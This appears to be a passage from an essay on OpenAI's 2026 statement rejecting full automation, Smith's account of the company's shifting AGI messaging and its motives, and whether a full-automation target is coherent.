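On 8 June 2026, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They said it would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep setting direction, making trade-offs and deciding what is worth doing.

Altman and Pachocki's statement that full automation would be dangerous is about whether it is desirable, not whether it is coherent. They could hardly call it dangerous without some idea of what it would be. Their statement is also consistent with the Charter definition, which requires only "most" work and concerns what machines can do. Even if a machine could decide what a company should build, the company's owners might prefer to decide for themselves.

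The same post lists three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". In the third, AGI seems to mean an assistant that helps each person with their own plans. That differs greatly from the Charter's wording, though the post also repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity.

Smith had described the change of message a month earlier, after Altman said that the purpose of AI was not to take people's jobs. He considers it more of an evolution than a reversal. In 2014 Altman warned of "a new idle class", and in 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero, but by 2024 he was saying that people would always find new things to do. By Smith's count, mentions of AGI in OpenAI's statements of principles fell from 12 in 2018 to two in 2026.

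Smith sees commercial and political reasons for the change. Polls showed Americans turning against AI, some politicians had begun to discuss nationalising AI companies, and OpenAI could present itself as friendlier to workers than Anthropic. He suspects many people in the industry still privately expect AI to make humans obsolete. But he welcomes the new message, because researchers who repeat that AI should help people work might start to build it that way.

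If Smith is right about the motives, they are a reason to doubt how firmly OpenAI holds its new position, but they don't affect whether the full-automation target is coherent. OpenAI could answer most of Toner's complaint by publishing an exact list of tasks, weights and tests. People would still have to decide whether they wanted anyone to build a machine that could do everything on the list.
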